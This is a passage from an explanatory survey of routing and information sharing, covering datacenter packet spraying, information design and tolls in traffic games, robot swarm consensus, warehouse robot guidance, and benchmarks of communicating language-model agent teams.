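*REPS* (Bonato, Kabbani and colleagues, 2024) found a somewhat larger benefit from current data. In this method, the sender reuses the labels of paths on which packets recently got through without a congestion warning. In simulations of networks with equal paths, it was up to 6 times as fast as fixed hashing but at most 1.25 times as fast as random spraying. Most of the improvement over fixed hashing came from using all the paths, which requires no knowledge of traffic.

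### A fixed rotation against the shortest queue

*Ofan* (McClure, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) gives the strongest result for ignoring congestion. It studies networks in which every node sends at full speed, so queues have no spare time to drain. With random spraying, queues in these networks grow with the square root of the message length *m*, because the number of packets that land on a given link varies by about √m.

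Sending each packet to the shortest queue does worse, and its queues grow in proportion to *m*. It balances the links going up almost perfectly. But the senders all transmit packets of the same size at the same rate, so their packets reach the switch in the same order each time, and each sender's packets keep taking the same port. They then descend by the same path and collide with other such streams. In this model the switch has fully up-to-date data about its own queues, but the queues that matter are further along the path.

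Ofan instead sends the packets for each group of destinations through all the upward ports in turn. In the mathematical model, queues stay below a fixed length however long the message is, and simulation results are consistent with this. The lower bound for fixed paths does not apply, because the traffic between any two nodes uses every path equally. Ofan is not strictly oblivious, since a packet's port depends on how many packets for that group came before it, but it uses no measure of congestion.

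In a simulated training run of a 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 1,024 GPUs, Ofan reduced communication time above the theoretical minimum by a factor of at least 16 compared with REPS and with congestion-aware switches. The effect on total time is smaller. In a simpler test with 1,024 nodes, a version of Ofan suited to current switches was about 11% faster than existing methods. The comparison also favours Ofan because it assumes that a single job with regular traffic has the network to itself.

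Another problem is that congestion-aware switches need extremely fresh data. Khashab and colleagues simulated a switch that sends each packet to the shortest of 256 queues. The queues were almost five times as long when the information was one microsecond old as when it was a tenth of a microsecond old, and by 2.5 microseconds the choices were practically random. NVIDIA addresses this by making the decisions in hardware, within a few tenths of a microsecond.

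Random spraying works badly when it shares the network with traffic on fixed paths. The fixed traffic crowds only some paths, but a sprayed connection uses all of them, and its sender may slow down on every path because of warnings from a few. *Congestion Control for Spraying with Congested Paths* (2025) models the resulting collapse in throughput. The Ultra Ethernet specification, a 2025 industry standard for such networks, recommends oblivious spraying with fast detection of lost packets, but advises senders to track the state of paths where other traffic interferes. It makes all of these methods optional, and Hoefler and colleagues consider it an open question which is best.

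### Failures and uneven capacity

Critics of fixed routing object that it works well only when all paths are equal and working. *High-Performance Routing with Multipathing and Path Diversity in Ethernet and HPC Networks* (2020) notes that random spraying can be optimal in a fat tree if all traffic uses it, but stops being optimal when failed links make the network asymmetric. In large training networks some links are always down, and *SpraySense* (2026) calls such unevenness "a steady state, not an exception".

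When a sender sprays packets evenly over several paths, one fault can reduce throughput much more than it reduces total capacity. If there are four paths, each with a capacity of 1, and one loses half its capacity, the total falls by an eighth, from 4 to 3.5. But a quarter of the packets still take the damaged path, which can carry only 0.5, so the sender cannot exceed a rate of 2, half the original maximum, without building up a queue. The sender could reach 3.5 by putting one-seventh of the packets on the damaged path and two-sevenths on each of the others.

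Those new shares depend on the capacity of the paths, not on who else is using them. The objection therefore supports keeping the map up to date, which is less demanding than tracking traffic. Ofan's results are consistent with this. Its switches skip ports that no longer lead to the destination but still ignore congestion, and in simulations with random link failures it outperformed the methods that respond to congestion. However, these simulations set each sender's rate to what the damaged network could carry, so they leave out the period before the fault is detected.

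Bonato and colleagues calculate that if switches take 10 milliseconds to stop using a failed link, a 400-gigabit connection could lose more than 120,000 packets in that time, compared with about 1,000 if the sender quickly falls back on paths that recently worked. During brief failures, their method was up to 100 times as fast as random spraying. In the earlier simulations by McClure and colleagues, with 1% of links down and no update to the switches' tables, senders that adapted to what happened to their own packets did clearly best. Switches that chose links using only their own queues did not have this advantage, because a dead link can have a short queue and so be chosen.

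Theorists have also begun to study how to repair fixed routes. *Expander Routing under Adversarial Deletions via Temporal Aggregation* (2026) starts from Valiant-style routes on a generalised hypercube and maintains them while an adversary deletes links.

OpenAI and Microsoft use a similar combination to train their largest models. *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (Araujo, Chow and colleagues, 2026) describes a network with dynamic routing switched off, so the tables in the switches generally don't change. Each connection starts with a set of fixed paths, typically 128 to 256, and rotates through them. It stops using a path for a while after a congestion warning. After a lost packet, it stops using the path until test packets show that it works again. This is close to semi-oblivious routing, except that each sender adapts separately and no central controller sets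 each path's share of the traffic.

Araujo and colleagues found that two layers of adaptation interfered with each other. The senders avoided a broken path within tens of microseconds, but the switches then rerouted as well and upset the balance the senders had just reached. With fixed routing tables, a training job on 75,000 GPUs lost about 580,000 packets when a switch failed, and about a quarter of its connections were affected. Throughput dipped briefly and recovered once the senders stopped using the affected paths. When the operators later rebooted the switch, the job did not slow down.

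## The view that agents should be told only selected information

A company that programs every sender in its data centre can choose their routes. A road authority can't do that with drivers, but it often knows things they don't, such as which road is blocked, and it can choose whom to tell. Information design is the study of how to make that choice so that drivers, each still pursuing their own goals, spend less time travelling in total.

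In *Reducing Congestion Through Information Design* (2025, first version 2017), Das, Kamenica and Mirka applied Bayesian persuasion to traffic. In this framework, a sender commits in advance to a rule for what to say in each situation, and the receivers know the rule. The paper shows that a suitable rule can reduce congestion when road conditions are uncertain.

The planner can simply recommend a road to each driver. Koessler, Scarsini and Tomala (2021), in *Information Design in Large Anonymous Games*, imagine a planner who sees the state of the roads, decides what share of drivers to send down each one, and picks those drivers at random. Each driver sees only their own recommendation and may ignore it. The plan must therefore meet the obedience condition, which is that a driver who knows the planner's rule and receives a recommendation does not expect to do better on any other road.

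Let p(θ) be the probability of state θ, y_a(θ) the share of drivers the planner sends to road a in that state, and c_a(θ) the resulting cost of road a. Obedience requires, for every pair of roads a and b,

Σ p(θ) y_a(θ) c_a(θ) ≤ Σ p(θ) y_a(θ) c_b(θ),

where the sums run over all states. Dividing both sides by the overall probability of receiving recommendation a turns them into the expected costs of the two roads for a driver who has just received it.

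### A safe road and a risky road

A very large number of drivers choose between two roads. The safe road always takes 1 unit of time. The risky road takes x units in a good state and x + 1 in a bad state, where x is the share of drivers who use it. The two states are equally likely, and only the planner knows which has occurred.

Without information, drivers expect the risky road to cost x + 0.5, so half of them take it and everyone's expected cost is 1. With full information, all of them take it in the good state and none in the bad state, and everyone's cost is again 1. A vaguer public report also leaves the expected cost at 1, because drivers who believe the state is bad with probability p take the risky road until x + p = 1. Cianfanelli, Ambrogio and Como study private signals in *Information design in Bayesian routing games* because public ones, including full disclosure, are known to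 be inefficient.

A planner who could command the drivers would send half of them down the risky road in the good state and none in the bad state, for an average travel time of 0.875. This plan fails if the planner can only give advice. A driver told to take the safe road can reason that the risky road would have a travel time of 1 in the bad state, the same as the safe road, and only 0.5 in the good state, so ignoring the advice can save time and never loses any.

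The planner has to send some drivers down the risky road even in the bad state, so that ignoring the recommendation is a gamble. Suppose the planner sends 70% of drivers there in the good state and 10% in the bad state.

| Advice received | Chance that the state is good | Expected cost of risky road | Cost of safe road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the risky road | 0.35/0.40 = 7/8 | 7/8 × 0.7 + 1/8 × 1.1 = 0.75 | 1 |
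| Take the safe road | 0.15/0.60 = 1/4 | 1/4 × 0.7 + 3/4 × 1.1 = 1.00 | 1 |

Both groups are willing to obey, although drivers who hear "safe" are indifferent. On average, 40% of drivers have an expected cost of 0.75 and 60% have a cost of 1, so the average cost is 0.90.

In *Information Design and Full Implementation in Nonatomic Games*, Koessler, Scarsini and Tomala (2025) solve a problem with the same mathematics, in which firms decide whether to enter a market without knowing their production costs. By their formula, the best obedient shares are about 65% and 15%, which lower the average cost slightly further, to 0.896.

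Koessler and colleagues proved that in games like this one, every equilibrium under the planner's rule produces the same traffic, even when drivers are indifferent between the roads. If many drivers who heard "safe" took the risky road, it would become more crowded and they would regret it. The planner can carry out the 70/10 plan by dividing drivers into ten equal groups and picking seven groups at random in the good state and one in the bad state.

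Advice can achieve the same result as commands if the bad state is bad enough. Suppose the bad state adds 1.25 to the cost of the risky road instead of 1. The planner can then send half the drivers onto that road in the good state and none in the bad state. Drivers who hear "safe" put the chance of a good state at one in three, so they expect the risky road to cost 1/3 × 0.5 + 2/3 × 1.25 = 1, and they follow the advice. *On Optimality of Private Information in Bayesian Routing Games* (2025) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for a fair policy of private signals to reach the system optimum.

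In their earlier paper, however, Koessler and colleagues proved that when a very large number of drivers already know the state of every road, and delay rises with traffic, no scheme of recommendations can change anyone's delay. On Pigou's roads, advice therefore can't help once all the drivers know which road is narrow. If they don't know, the planner's best policy is to say nothing and let them choose by coin toss.

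### Informing only some drivers

A planner can also tell some drivers the true state and tell the rest nothing. If a share s of the drivers in the last example always learn the state, they take the risky road when it is good and avoid it when it is bad. The others divide between the roads until both have the same expected cost. The average cost is then 1 − s(1 − s)/4. It is lowest, at 0.9375, when half the drivers are informed, and returns to 1 when all of them are.

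The informed half of the agents have an average delay of 0.875 and the uninformed half have a delay of 1, so the uninformed agents have an incentive to get the information. As more of them got it, the benefit would gradually disappear.

In other networks, informing more drivers than necessary does no harm. *Value of Information in Bayesian Routing Games* (Wu, Amin and Ozdaglar, 2018) gives an example with two roads that each take 20 units of time when empty. Congestion on the second road adds a delay of twice the share of drivers using it. On the first road, the delay equals the share of drivers using it on a normal day and three times that share after an incident, which happens one day in five. When no one knows whether there has been an incident, about 59% of drivers take the first road every day, and the average delay is 0.82. When everyone knows, 67% take it on normal days and 40% on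 incident days, and the average delay falls to 0.77.

Switching between those two patterns requires 27% of drivers to change roads, so informing 27% is enough. The first drivers to be informed gain an advantage of about 0.19 per trip, which shrinks as more are informed and disappears at 27%. Informing more people after that changes neither the traffic nor anyone's average travel time. No planner could improve on this result, because the time that congestion adds on each road is proportional to the traffic there, as it was for the twelve vehicles on two changing roads. *Effects of Information Heterogeneity in Bayesian Routing Games* (2016) also finds a threshold above which informed and uninformed drivers have the same travel times.

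Wu and colleagues' general results apply to any network and any number of competing traffic services. One service's subscribers do better than another's only while the first service's number of subscribers is below a threshold, and uninformed drivers never do better than informed ones.

The best policy also depends on what the planner wants. In *Information Design for Regulating Traffic Flows under Uncertain Network State*, Wu and Amin (2019) consider a city that wants to keep traffic on one of two routes below a limit, for example because navigation apps have been sending drivers through residential streets. The city sends a noisy signal about incidents on the other route to a fixed share of drivers. If incidents are unlikely, the city does best to send no information, and traffic stays within the limit. If incidents are likely, it can keep the excess traffic as small as possible provided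 the signal reaches more than a certain share of drivers, which is always below 100%. Researchers have also run laboratory experiments in which they informed only some participants, to test whether people respond as these models predict.

### Telling drivers how much a road has slowed

Navigation apps can report a route's travel time and how much slower the route is than when it is empty. *Providing Slowdown Information to Improve Selfish Routing* (Brown, 2022) models drivers who dislike slowdowns apart from the time they lose. Such a driver judges a road by ℓ(x) − γβℓ(0), where ℓ(x) is its travel time with traffic x, ℓ(0) is its travel time when empty, β is the driver's sensitivity to slowdowns and γ is the strength of the signal.

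On Pigou's roads this can achieve the planner's optimum. The wide road never slows down, while all the travel time on the narrow road comes from congestion. If γβ is one half for every driver, they treat the wide road as though it took half a minute, and 500 of them take the narrow road, which is the optimal number. The signal has the same effect as a toll because it makes drivers give more weight to the travel time that comes from congestion.

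Brown proved that on parallel roads with travel times of the form axᵈ + b, the signal never raises total travel time if γ is at most d/(d + 1), which is one half for linear delays. If the network can have other shapes, even an arbitrarily weak signal raises total travel time for some network and some mix of drivers. If all drivers were equally sensitive, a signal within the limit would not raise total travel time on any network with delays of this form, so the harm depends on differences in sensitivity.

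### Changing what agents minimise

Full information was useless on the safe and risky roads because drivers ignored the delay they caused others on the risky one. A planner can correct this with a toll equal to that delay. When a share x of drivers use the risky road, a little more traffic there delays the others by a total of x per unit added. At the optimum in the good state, x is 0.5, so the toll is 0.5. With full information and this toll, half the drivers take the risky road in the good state and none take it in the bad state, which is what a planner who could assign routes would choose.

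| Policy | On risky road, good state | On risky road, bad state | Average cost before tolls |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information | 50% | 50% | 1 |
| Full information | 100% | 0% | 1 |
| Truth told to half the drivers | 75% | 25% | 0.9375 |
| No information, toll of 0.25 | 25% | 25% | 0.9375 |
| Private advice | 70% | 10% | 0.90 |
| Best private advice | 65% | 15% | 0.896 |
| Full information, toll of 0.5 | 50% | 0% | 0.875 |

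With the right tolls, selfish drivers behave like a team with a common goal, and more information helps again. But drivers don't benefit directly. With full information and a toll of 0.5, each driver still pays 1 including the toll, and the authority collects the whole gain as revenue, about 0.125 per driver on average. Drivers keep the gain from private advice, though it is smaller.

Computer programs don't need tolls, since their designers can change their goals. Wolpert and Tumer (2011), in *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox*, treat tolls as a special case of this approach, which they call Collective Intelligence. They give each agent its own score, calculated as

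score = G(what happened) − G(what happened, with the agent's effects removed),

where G is the performance of the whole system. The agent's choice cannot affect the second term, so any choice that raises its score raises G by the same amount. On Pigou's narrow road, the score would count both a driver's own journey and the delay to everyone else, so it would have the same effect as charging the right toll.

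Scoring every agent on G alone would also align their goals, but an agent in a large network could hardly detect the effect of its own choices on the total. Subtracting the second term removes much of the variation that other agents cause, so the agent can learn from its score.

Wolpert and Tumer tested the method on simulated networks of 5 to 18 routers. They compared it with routers that saw the recent load on every router and sent each packet down the path with the lowest current cost. The Collective Intelligence routers used a very simple learning program that looked up the most similar past situation and assumed the same choice would earn the same score. They had less information than the other routers because they couldn't directly see the loads elsewhere. The table shows the average cost per packet in some of the tests, before and after the experimenters added links.

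| Network and load | Before, shortest path | Before, Collective Intelligence | After, shortest path | After, Collective Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bootes, 2 and 1 packets | 8.07 | 8.07 | 10.40 | 7.88 |
| Hex, 4 packets | 72.00 | 72.25 | 87.37 | 73.41 |
| Ray, 2 and 2 packets | 143.6 | 143.7 | 124.4 | 126.9 |
| Ray, 4 and 4 packets | 165.4 | 166.0 | 197.7 | 165.6 |
| Ray, 6 and 6 packets | 186.7 | 187.4 | 205.1 | 191.6 |

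Hex is Braess's network. On Bootes, shortest-path routing had a 32% higher cost than Collective Intelligence after the new link opened (10.40 against 7.88). On Ray, shortest-path routers did slightly better in light traffic, when the new links were worth using and using them delayed others little. In heavier traffic, the new links sharply raised the shortest-path routers' costs, while the other routers' costs stayed about the same or rose slightly.

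These agents won with less information for only about half of their decisions. A version of the method with full knowledge of the loads made the rest, to stand in for a better learning program. Without it, the agents only matched shortest-path routing on Hex and did worse on Ray. *Collective Intelligence and Braess' Paradox* (Tumer and Wolpert, 2000), an earlier version of the work, reported a gap of up to 23%, with each router choosing at random between its own preferred path and the shortest one. The experiments are therefore better evidence for the value of well-shaped goals than for the value of having less information, since routers with full knowledge did well or badly depending on which goal they pursued.

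### Advice against a toll in the laboratory

Wen Lu (2025), in *Persuade or Price?*, tested private advice and a toll on 170 people in groups of five. Each player chose between box A, which paid 30 points in a good state and 10 in a bad one, and box B, which paid 30 − 5X when X players chose it. The best outcome was for nobody to choose B in the good state and for two players to choose it in the bad state. After ten rounds without help, half the sessions had ten rounds with a 5-point toll on B, and the other half had ten with advice. The advice was for all five players to choose A in the good state, and for two of them, picked at random, to choose B in the bad state.

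About 75% of players followed the advice. In the bad state, however, the average number choosing B rose from 1.73 to 2.49, overshooting the target of two, mainly because more than a quarter of the players who heard "choose A" chose B anyway. Lu interprets this as players deliberately betting that others would obey and leave B uncrowded.

If so, it was a poor gamble. A player told to choose A could expect 22.5 points from obeying, and 21.25 from choosing B if everyone else obeyed. Others chose B so often that its expected payoff was only about 18. The players knew that the good state was more likely after that advice, but they weren't told the exact odds, so some may have misjudged them.

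Lu reports that group payoffs fell by 5.9% with advice and rose by 2.9% with the toll, but these results are hard to reconcile with the paper's counts of players' choices. Those counts and the payoff rules imply that the average group payoff rose from about 95 to 101 points with advice, mainly because fewer players chose B in the good state. With the toll, it rose from about 96 to 101 before deducting the toll. The experiment is good evidence that people disobey advice even when following it would earn them more, but it doesn't show clearly that a toll works better than advice.

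### Honesty, rival advisers and unknown demand

Some drivers who follow selective advice lose time that the planner could have saved them. Under the 70/10 plan, 30% of drivers take the safe road in the good state and have a travel time of 1, while the risky road takes 0.7. In the bad state, the 10% on the risky road have a travel time of 1.1, when the safe road would have taken 1.

Defenders of the plan can reply that it deceives nobody if the rule is public. A driver who hears "safe" knows there is a one in four chance that the risky road is in its good state, and still cannot expect to gain by switching. If the planner picks new groups each day, everyone takes a turn on the longer route, and every driver's average cost is 0.90 instead of 1. This defence depends on the planner's aim, because a city could use the same methods to keep cars off residential streets and leave drivers worse off.

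It also doesn't cover false signals. Brown found that a planner who knows roughly how sensitive drivers are may do best to exaggerate. With linear delays on parallel roads that are all in use, the best factor γ by which to multiply the reported slowdown is 1/(β_L + β_U), where β_L and β_U are the lowest and highest sensitivities. If these are 0.2 and 0.4, the planner should overstate every slowdown by two-thirds. Total delay would then be at most about 4% above the optimum, compared with up to a third above it without a signal. In Brown's model, drivers react to the reported slowdown by instinct, but drivers who learned of the exaggeration might start to discount it.

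Rival advisers are a more practical threat. If one driver leaves the 70/10 scheme for an app that always reports the true state, that driver's cost is 0.7 in the good state and 1 in the bad state. This averages 0.85, compared with 0.90 for everyone who stays. If all drivers switch, the average returns to 1. Wu and colleagues found that when travellers can choose among services, they keep moving to whichever gives an advantage until everyone has the same expected cost, which may not be the lowest a planner could achieve. Drivers can also undo the scheme without a rival app by comparing their messages. If seven out of ten have heard "risky", they can all infer that the state is good.

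The planner must also know how many drivers there will be. Drivers are only just willing to follow the 70/10 plan, so it starts to fail as soon as they know that traffic is lighter than the planner assumed. With 20% fewer drivers, those who hear "safe" would expect the risky road to cost 0.95, and some of them would take it. If the planner sent 80% of drivers to the risky road in the good state instead of 70%, drivers would obey even with 20% less traffic, but the average cost at normal demand would rise from 0.90 to 0.925.

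A toll is less sensitive to demand in this example. If drivers have full information, a toll of 0.5 limits traffic on the risky road in the good state to the optimal amount, as long as at least half the expected number of drivers travel. The authority still has to know how delay rises with traffic and have the power to charge drivers.

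## Does a shared goal remove the harm? Robot teams and AI agent teams

Designers can give robots and software agents the same goal, which lets researchers test whether information can do harm even when the team members' interests don't conflict. In theory, information cannot hurt a perfect team, but real teams have to deal with late or false messages, the effort of sending and reading them, and poor rules for using them.

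### Fifty robots and a better site

In *When less is more*, Talamali, Saha and colleagues (2021) had a swarm of 50 small robots agree on the best of several sites and revise the choice when the sites changed. The University of Sheffield's announcement of the work, *Less chat can help robots make better decisions*, gives the example of a swarm that watches a forest fire and has to redirect help when the fire changes direction.

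The robots, called Kilobots, move at about 1 cm per second and exchange infrared messages with robots up to about 10 cm away. They wandered around an arena one metre square. The sites were virtual. When a robot came within 20 cm of a site, an overhead system gave it a noisy reading of the site's quality, from 0 to 1. Each robot could remember only the site it currently supported.

Every half second, each robot broadcast the location of its site with a probability equal to the quality it had measured, so supporters of better sites sent more messages. The messages left out the quality to stop one robot's bad reading from spreading. Every two seconds, each robot picked one of its neighbours' messages at random. If the message named a different site, the robot dropped its own choice, stopped broadcasting and listened for more messages. It then went to the site its neighbours favoured, measured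 the quality and began to broadcast again. Researchers call this response cross-inhibition, and honeybees do something similar when they choose a nest. A robot could also switch if it came across a site that seemed better than its own.

In the main test, all the robots began by supporting a blue site with a quality of 0.6. A red site with a quality of 0.8 then appeared. Talamali and colleagues counted a run as a success if support for red averaged more than 80% over the last ten minutes. When messages travelled only 10 cm, the swarm succeeded in all 100 simulations and all six runs with real robots. When every robot could receive messages from every other robot, the swarm often stayed with blue. In simpler simulations, no fully connected swarm of more than ten robots moved to the better site.

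In longer runs, the robots with short-range messages also adapted when the red site disappeared and when the two remaining sites swapped qualities. But the best range was not the shortest possible, because robots with very short ranges rarely met another robot to tell, and the swarm took longer to change.

### Why the majority prevails

When a better site appears, only a few robots know about it at first, so their messages are a small share of all those sent. Suppose one robot supports red, the better site, while the other 49 support blue, and every robot can receive every message. About 97% of the messages a blue supporter receives are for blue. If it picks a message for red, it drops blue, but it still hears almost only messages for blue and soon supports blue again. Meanwhile, the red supporter is almost certain to pick a message for blue and drop red. If messages travel only a short distance,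 a robot near the red supporter might have just two or three neighbours. Red then makes up a large share of what it hears, and a small group of red supporters can form.

Talamali and colleagues also modelled a simpler rule, under which a robot adopts the site in the message at once. Let *x* be the share of robots that support the new site, *y* the share that support the old one, and q_x and q_y the two qualities. Leaving out the robots' own discoveries, support for the new site changes at the rate

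dx/dt = q_x x · cy/(1 + cy) − q_y y · cx/(1 + cx),

where *c* rises with the area that a message covers and with the number of robots. The positive term counts robots that the new site's supporters win over, and the negative term counts supporters they lose.

When *c* is small, the two terms are close to c·q_x·x·y and c·q_y·x·y, so the better site gains supporters however few it has. When *c* is large, a lone supporter in a swarm of 50 gains little from reaching more robots, because its message competes with so many others, but all 49 opponents can reach it. If the better site has quality 0.8, the other has 0.6, and only one robot supports the better site, its gains are about 1.2 times its losses at *c* = 0.1. At *c* = 10, its losses are almost 7 times its gains. The minority's handicap is worst when the swarm has already agreed on a site, and it disappears when the two groups are about the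 same size.

The robots had no conflict of interest, and the experiment did not penalize sending messages. The harm came from stale information, because most messages repeated a judgement that had been right only until the red site appeared. The robots kept one another from switching at all, whereas the ARPANET's nodes went back and forth between two links.

A better rule might have avoided this without limiting the range. The messages did not include a site's quality or when the sender had last checked it, so a robot could not give more weight to more recent information. Talamali and colleagues suggest that robots could vary their own range based on how old their information is, and that robots with more memory could make better decisions.

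The University of Sheffield announcement says the study disproves the theory that more connections always make information exchange more effective. The paper's results support this, because short-range messages were best for robots with noisy sensors that had to vote on a changing situation. In simulations, this also held when robots followed the majority of their neighbours instead of one random neighbour. But full connection spread news fastest when robots only had to pass it on and did not vote, and robots with perfect sensors did well with no communication at all.

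How robots handle disagreement matters, as does the number of messages they exchange. Zakir, Carletti and colleagues (2025), in *Bio-inspired decision making in robot swarms under biases*, compared two rules on 50 Kilobots when some of the information was misleading. In one setting, the worse option was more common on the arena floor, so robots that relied on what they saw there tended to choose it. Swarms in which robots copied a neighbour often became deadlocked. Swarms using the other rule, cross-inhibition, agreed faster and more reliably over a wide range of conditions. The study did not vary communication range, so it does not test the earlier result.

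### Live guidance for a warehouse fleet

Warehouse robots can benefit greatly from live traffic data if somebody designs the response for the whole fleet. In *Online Guidance Graph Optimization for Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding*, Zang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) simulated 600 robots in a warehouse with 1,091 free cells, so robots filled more than half of them. Each robot received a new destination as soon as it reached its current one. The table shows the average number of destinations the fleet reached per time step.

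| Guidance | Throughput |
|---|---|
| None | 3.18 |
| Fixed | 6.42 |
| Updated from live traffic | 8.66 |

Without guidance, each robot prefers the move that brings it closest to its destination, and a priority rule determines which robot gives way. Robots have no interests of their own, but they still crowd onto the shortest paths much as selfish drivers do. Guidance assigns a weight to each move between neighbouring cells and to waiting in a cell. Each robot then chooses the path with the lowest total weight, so a high weight works like a toll that diverts traffic from a busy aisle.

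In the live system, a small neural network sets the penalty for using each link. It updates these penalties at regular intervals, based on how many robots have recently used each link and where the robots are now heading. To train the network, a search program generates a batch of candidate networks and runs the whole simulated warehouse with each one. It scores them by throughput, without considering any robot's own journey time, then generates the next batch close to the best candidates and repeats the process. The fixed guidance came from a similar search, but its penalties stayed the same throughout the run.

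Fixed guidance, which uses no live data, accounted for about 59% of the total improvement. Live updates raised throughput by a further 35%. All 600 robots respond to the same updated guidance, which could have caused herding. But a network that sent the whole fleet down one empty aisle would have had low throughput in the training simulations, so the search would have moved away from it. Live data alone do not guarantee good results. On some maps, the trained networks achieved up to 52% more throughput than hand-written formulas that also used live data.

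Updating the guidance takes computing time, because the system must recalculate the robots' distances to their destinations whenever the guidance changes. Zang and colleagues also tried a version that reduces computation by planning a robot's path only when the robot receives a new destination, but the path can be out of date before the robot arrives.

### Late, lost and false messages

*AgentComm-Bench* (Bansal and Gangwani, 2026) tested how communication faults affect a team of four simulated agents. In its navigation task, a coordinator sent each agent a series of three waypoints on a 20 × 20 grid. The table shows the share of waypoints the team reached with each fault at its most severe.

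| Communication | Waypoints reached |
|---|---|
| Working normally | 96.7% |
| Half-second delay | 65.8% |
| 80% of messages lost | 10.0% |
| No messages | 3.6% |
| Information not refreshed for 20 steps | 2.5% |

Agents without messages didn't know where to go and wandered at random, so the rise from 3.6% to 96.7% doesn't measure the value of extra traffic information. The effect of the delay is more informative. Agents made 10 to 15 decisions during the half-second delay, so they often chased outdated waypoints, but late messages were still much better than none.

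In another task, inaccurate messages were worse than none. The four agents each watched part of the same area and combined their observations into a map of objects. They scored 95.8 out of 100 on accuracy whether or not they communicated, but the score fell to 14.0 when the shared data were stale or partly false. The combined map showed an object wherever any agent reported one, so false reports filled it with objects that did not exist. Lost messages did not lower the score, because they added nothing to the map.

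These agents shared a goal and faced no penalty for communicating, so the harm came entirely from the content of the messages and how the team used it. Every agent would have done better by ignoring its teammates. The result shows how far a team can fall below the theoretical ideal when it trusts every message equally. It does not contradict the theory of teams, because a method that compared reports or discounted old ones might have prevented much of the damage.

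In the benchmark, when 40% of messages were lost, sending each message twice raised the share of waypoints reached from 55.0% to 86.1% but doubled the traffic. When the agents had to fit both copies into the original bandwidth, each copy could carry only half the grid, and the team reached 34.2% of its waypoints even on a perfect channel.

### Announcing a task before doing it

Much of what a team could communicate may be unnecessary. *Minimum Sufficient Communication for Independent Behaviour Tree Robot Teams* (2026) tested which messages matter in a simulated warehouse with four robots and 12 tasks. The robots knew every task's location from the start. Each went to the nearest task it could do, skipping any it believed were finished or claimed by another robot. A run succeeded if the team completed every task within 50 steps.

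When robots announced only the tasks they had finished, the team succeeded in 13% of runs. When they also announced each task they were about to do and each task they gave up, the team succeeded in 97.67% of runs, and duplicate work fell from an average of 14.67 actions per run to zero. Removing the announcements about giving up a task made no difference. With eight robots and 24 tasks, the success rate was 1% when robots announced only finished tasks and 95.67% when they also announced the tasks they were about to do.

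A notice that a job is finished often comes too late, because another robot may already have crossed the warehouse to do it. When a robot claims a job beforehand, the others learn where it is about to go. Mitzenmacher's bulletin board worked for much the same reason when it immediately added each new job to the queue chosen for it.

The study also compared these short messages, completion notices and claims, with a system in which every robot broadcast everything it knew at every step. In 3,000 fresh runs of the four-robot case, the success rate was 95.40% with short messages and 97.33% with full broadcasting, which used about 90 times as much traffic. In the larger warehouse, the rates were 96.33% and 99.10%, and full broadcasting used about 180 times as much traffic. The extra information helped a little, as the theory of teams predicts. However, traffic did not slow the robots in the simulation,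 so congestion on a real wireless network could cancel the gain.

Communication does not help some teams. When each of the four robots could do a different kind of task, no two competed for the same one, and the team succeeded in the same 93.37% of runs with no messages as with full broadcasting. Teams needed more traffic when channels were unreliable. When each message took two steps to arrive and had a 10% chance of being lost, the adequate method with the least traffic, among those retested, had robots repeat information about their tasks and status. It used about 10% of the traffic of full broadcasting.

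The timing of messages mattered as well as their quantity. In a further test, the eight robots had to save up an allowance before they could send a message. They sent about 570 to 670 bits per decision, compared with 740 under the successful scheme, but success fell to between 2% and 11% because delayed or missing claims could not stop two robots from setting out for the same task.

### Finding help in a network of language-model agents

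Teams of agents built on language models face a similar problem when they need help from one another. The agents in *DecArena* (Cheng, Rokhlenko and colleagues, 2026) work towards one correct answer, unlike the language models that pursue their own interests in congestion games. The benchmark spreads tools from a bank of more than 100,000 across a network of agents, giving each tool to only one agent. An agent can see only its own tools and contact only its neighbours. If it is asked for a tool it does not have, it can refuse or pass the request on.

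Each of the 140 tasks requires the agents to run one or more tools, sometimes using the output of one as the input to the next. The tools apply secret codes, so a language model cannot guess the answer and has to find the tool's owner. The table compares several ways of routing requests, all with the same language model. Efficiency is a score out of 100 that falls when agents make unnecessary requests or take too many rounds.

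| Method | Tasks solved | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent decides from what it can see | 5.2% | 37.5 |
| Numerical Q-routing | 5.0% | 80.1 |
| First agent knows the route to each tool | 33.6% | 68.7 |
| Every request goes to all neighbours | 40.6% | 45.7 |
| GraphHarness | 53.7% | 71.5 |

Numerical Q-routing, which adapts Boyan and Littman's method for routing packets, sent few unnecessary requests but rarely found the tools. In GraphHarness, neighbouring agents exchange summaries of what they can reach before the test begins, and each agent then learns from the results of its requests. GraphHarness solved more tasks than broadcasting and made fewer unnecessary requests.

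Cheng and colleagues describe central access to a registry of tools and their owners as the upper limit on success, but the main comparison gives no score for the registry and marks it only as out of context. The nearest test in the table gave full directions to the first agent alone. That team solved fewer tasks than the broadcasting team, perhaps because the agents along the way did not have the directions and could send a request the wrong way.

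In another test, the agents formed a ring and received two recommendations about which neighbour to ask. The team solved 53.7% of tasks when both were correct, but only 27.2% when one was correct and the other pointed the opposite way. Because the agents received two recommendations in both cases, this does not show that an extra message did harm. Testing that would require comparing one correct recommendation with the same recommendation plus a wrong one.

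### One agent or a team

Dividing work among several language-model agents can also lower performance, but a team's poor results do not prove that its messages were harmful. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. The study used nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and gave teams and single agents the same tools and the same total number of reasoning rounds.

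In one kind of team, the agents worked separately and a program joined their results without checking them. In the others, agents reported to a coordinator, exchanged messages with one another, or did both. The table shows the relative difference between each team's score and a single agent's.

| Task | Agents working separately | Best team with communication |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% | +80.8% |
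| Web research | −35% | +9.2% |
| Office tasks | −11% | +5.6% |
| Software repair | −14.9% | −2.1% |
| Planning in Minecraft | −70.0% | −39.1% |

Teams did well on financial analysis because they could split it into parts. One agent could read company filings while another followed the news, and the coordinator combined their findings. In the planning task, each step depended on the one before. A single agent could look up a recipe, place the ingredients and make the item in three turns. A team with a coordinator assigned one agent to look up the recipe and another to check an inventory everyone could already see, but only the third agent's work was necessary.

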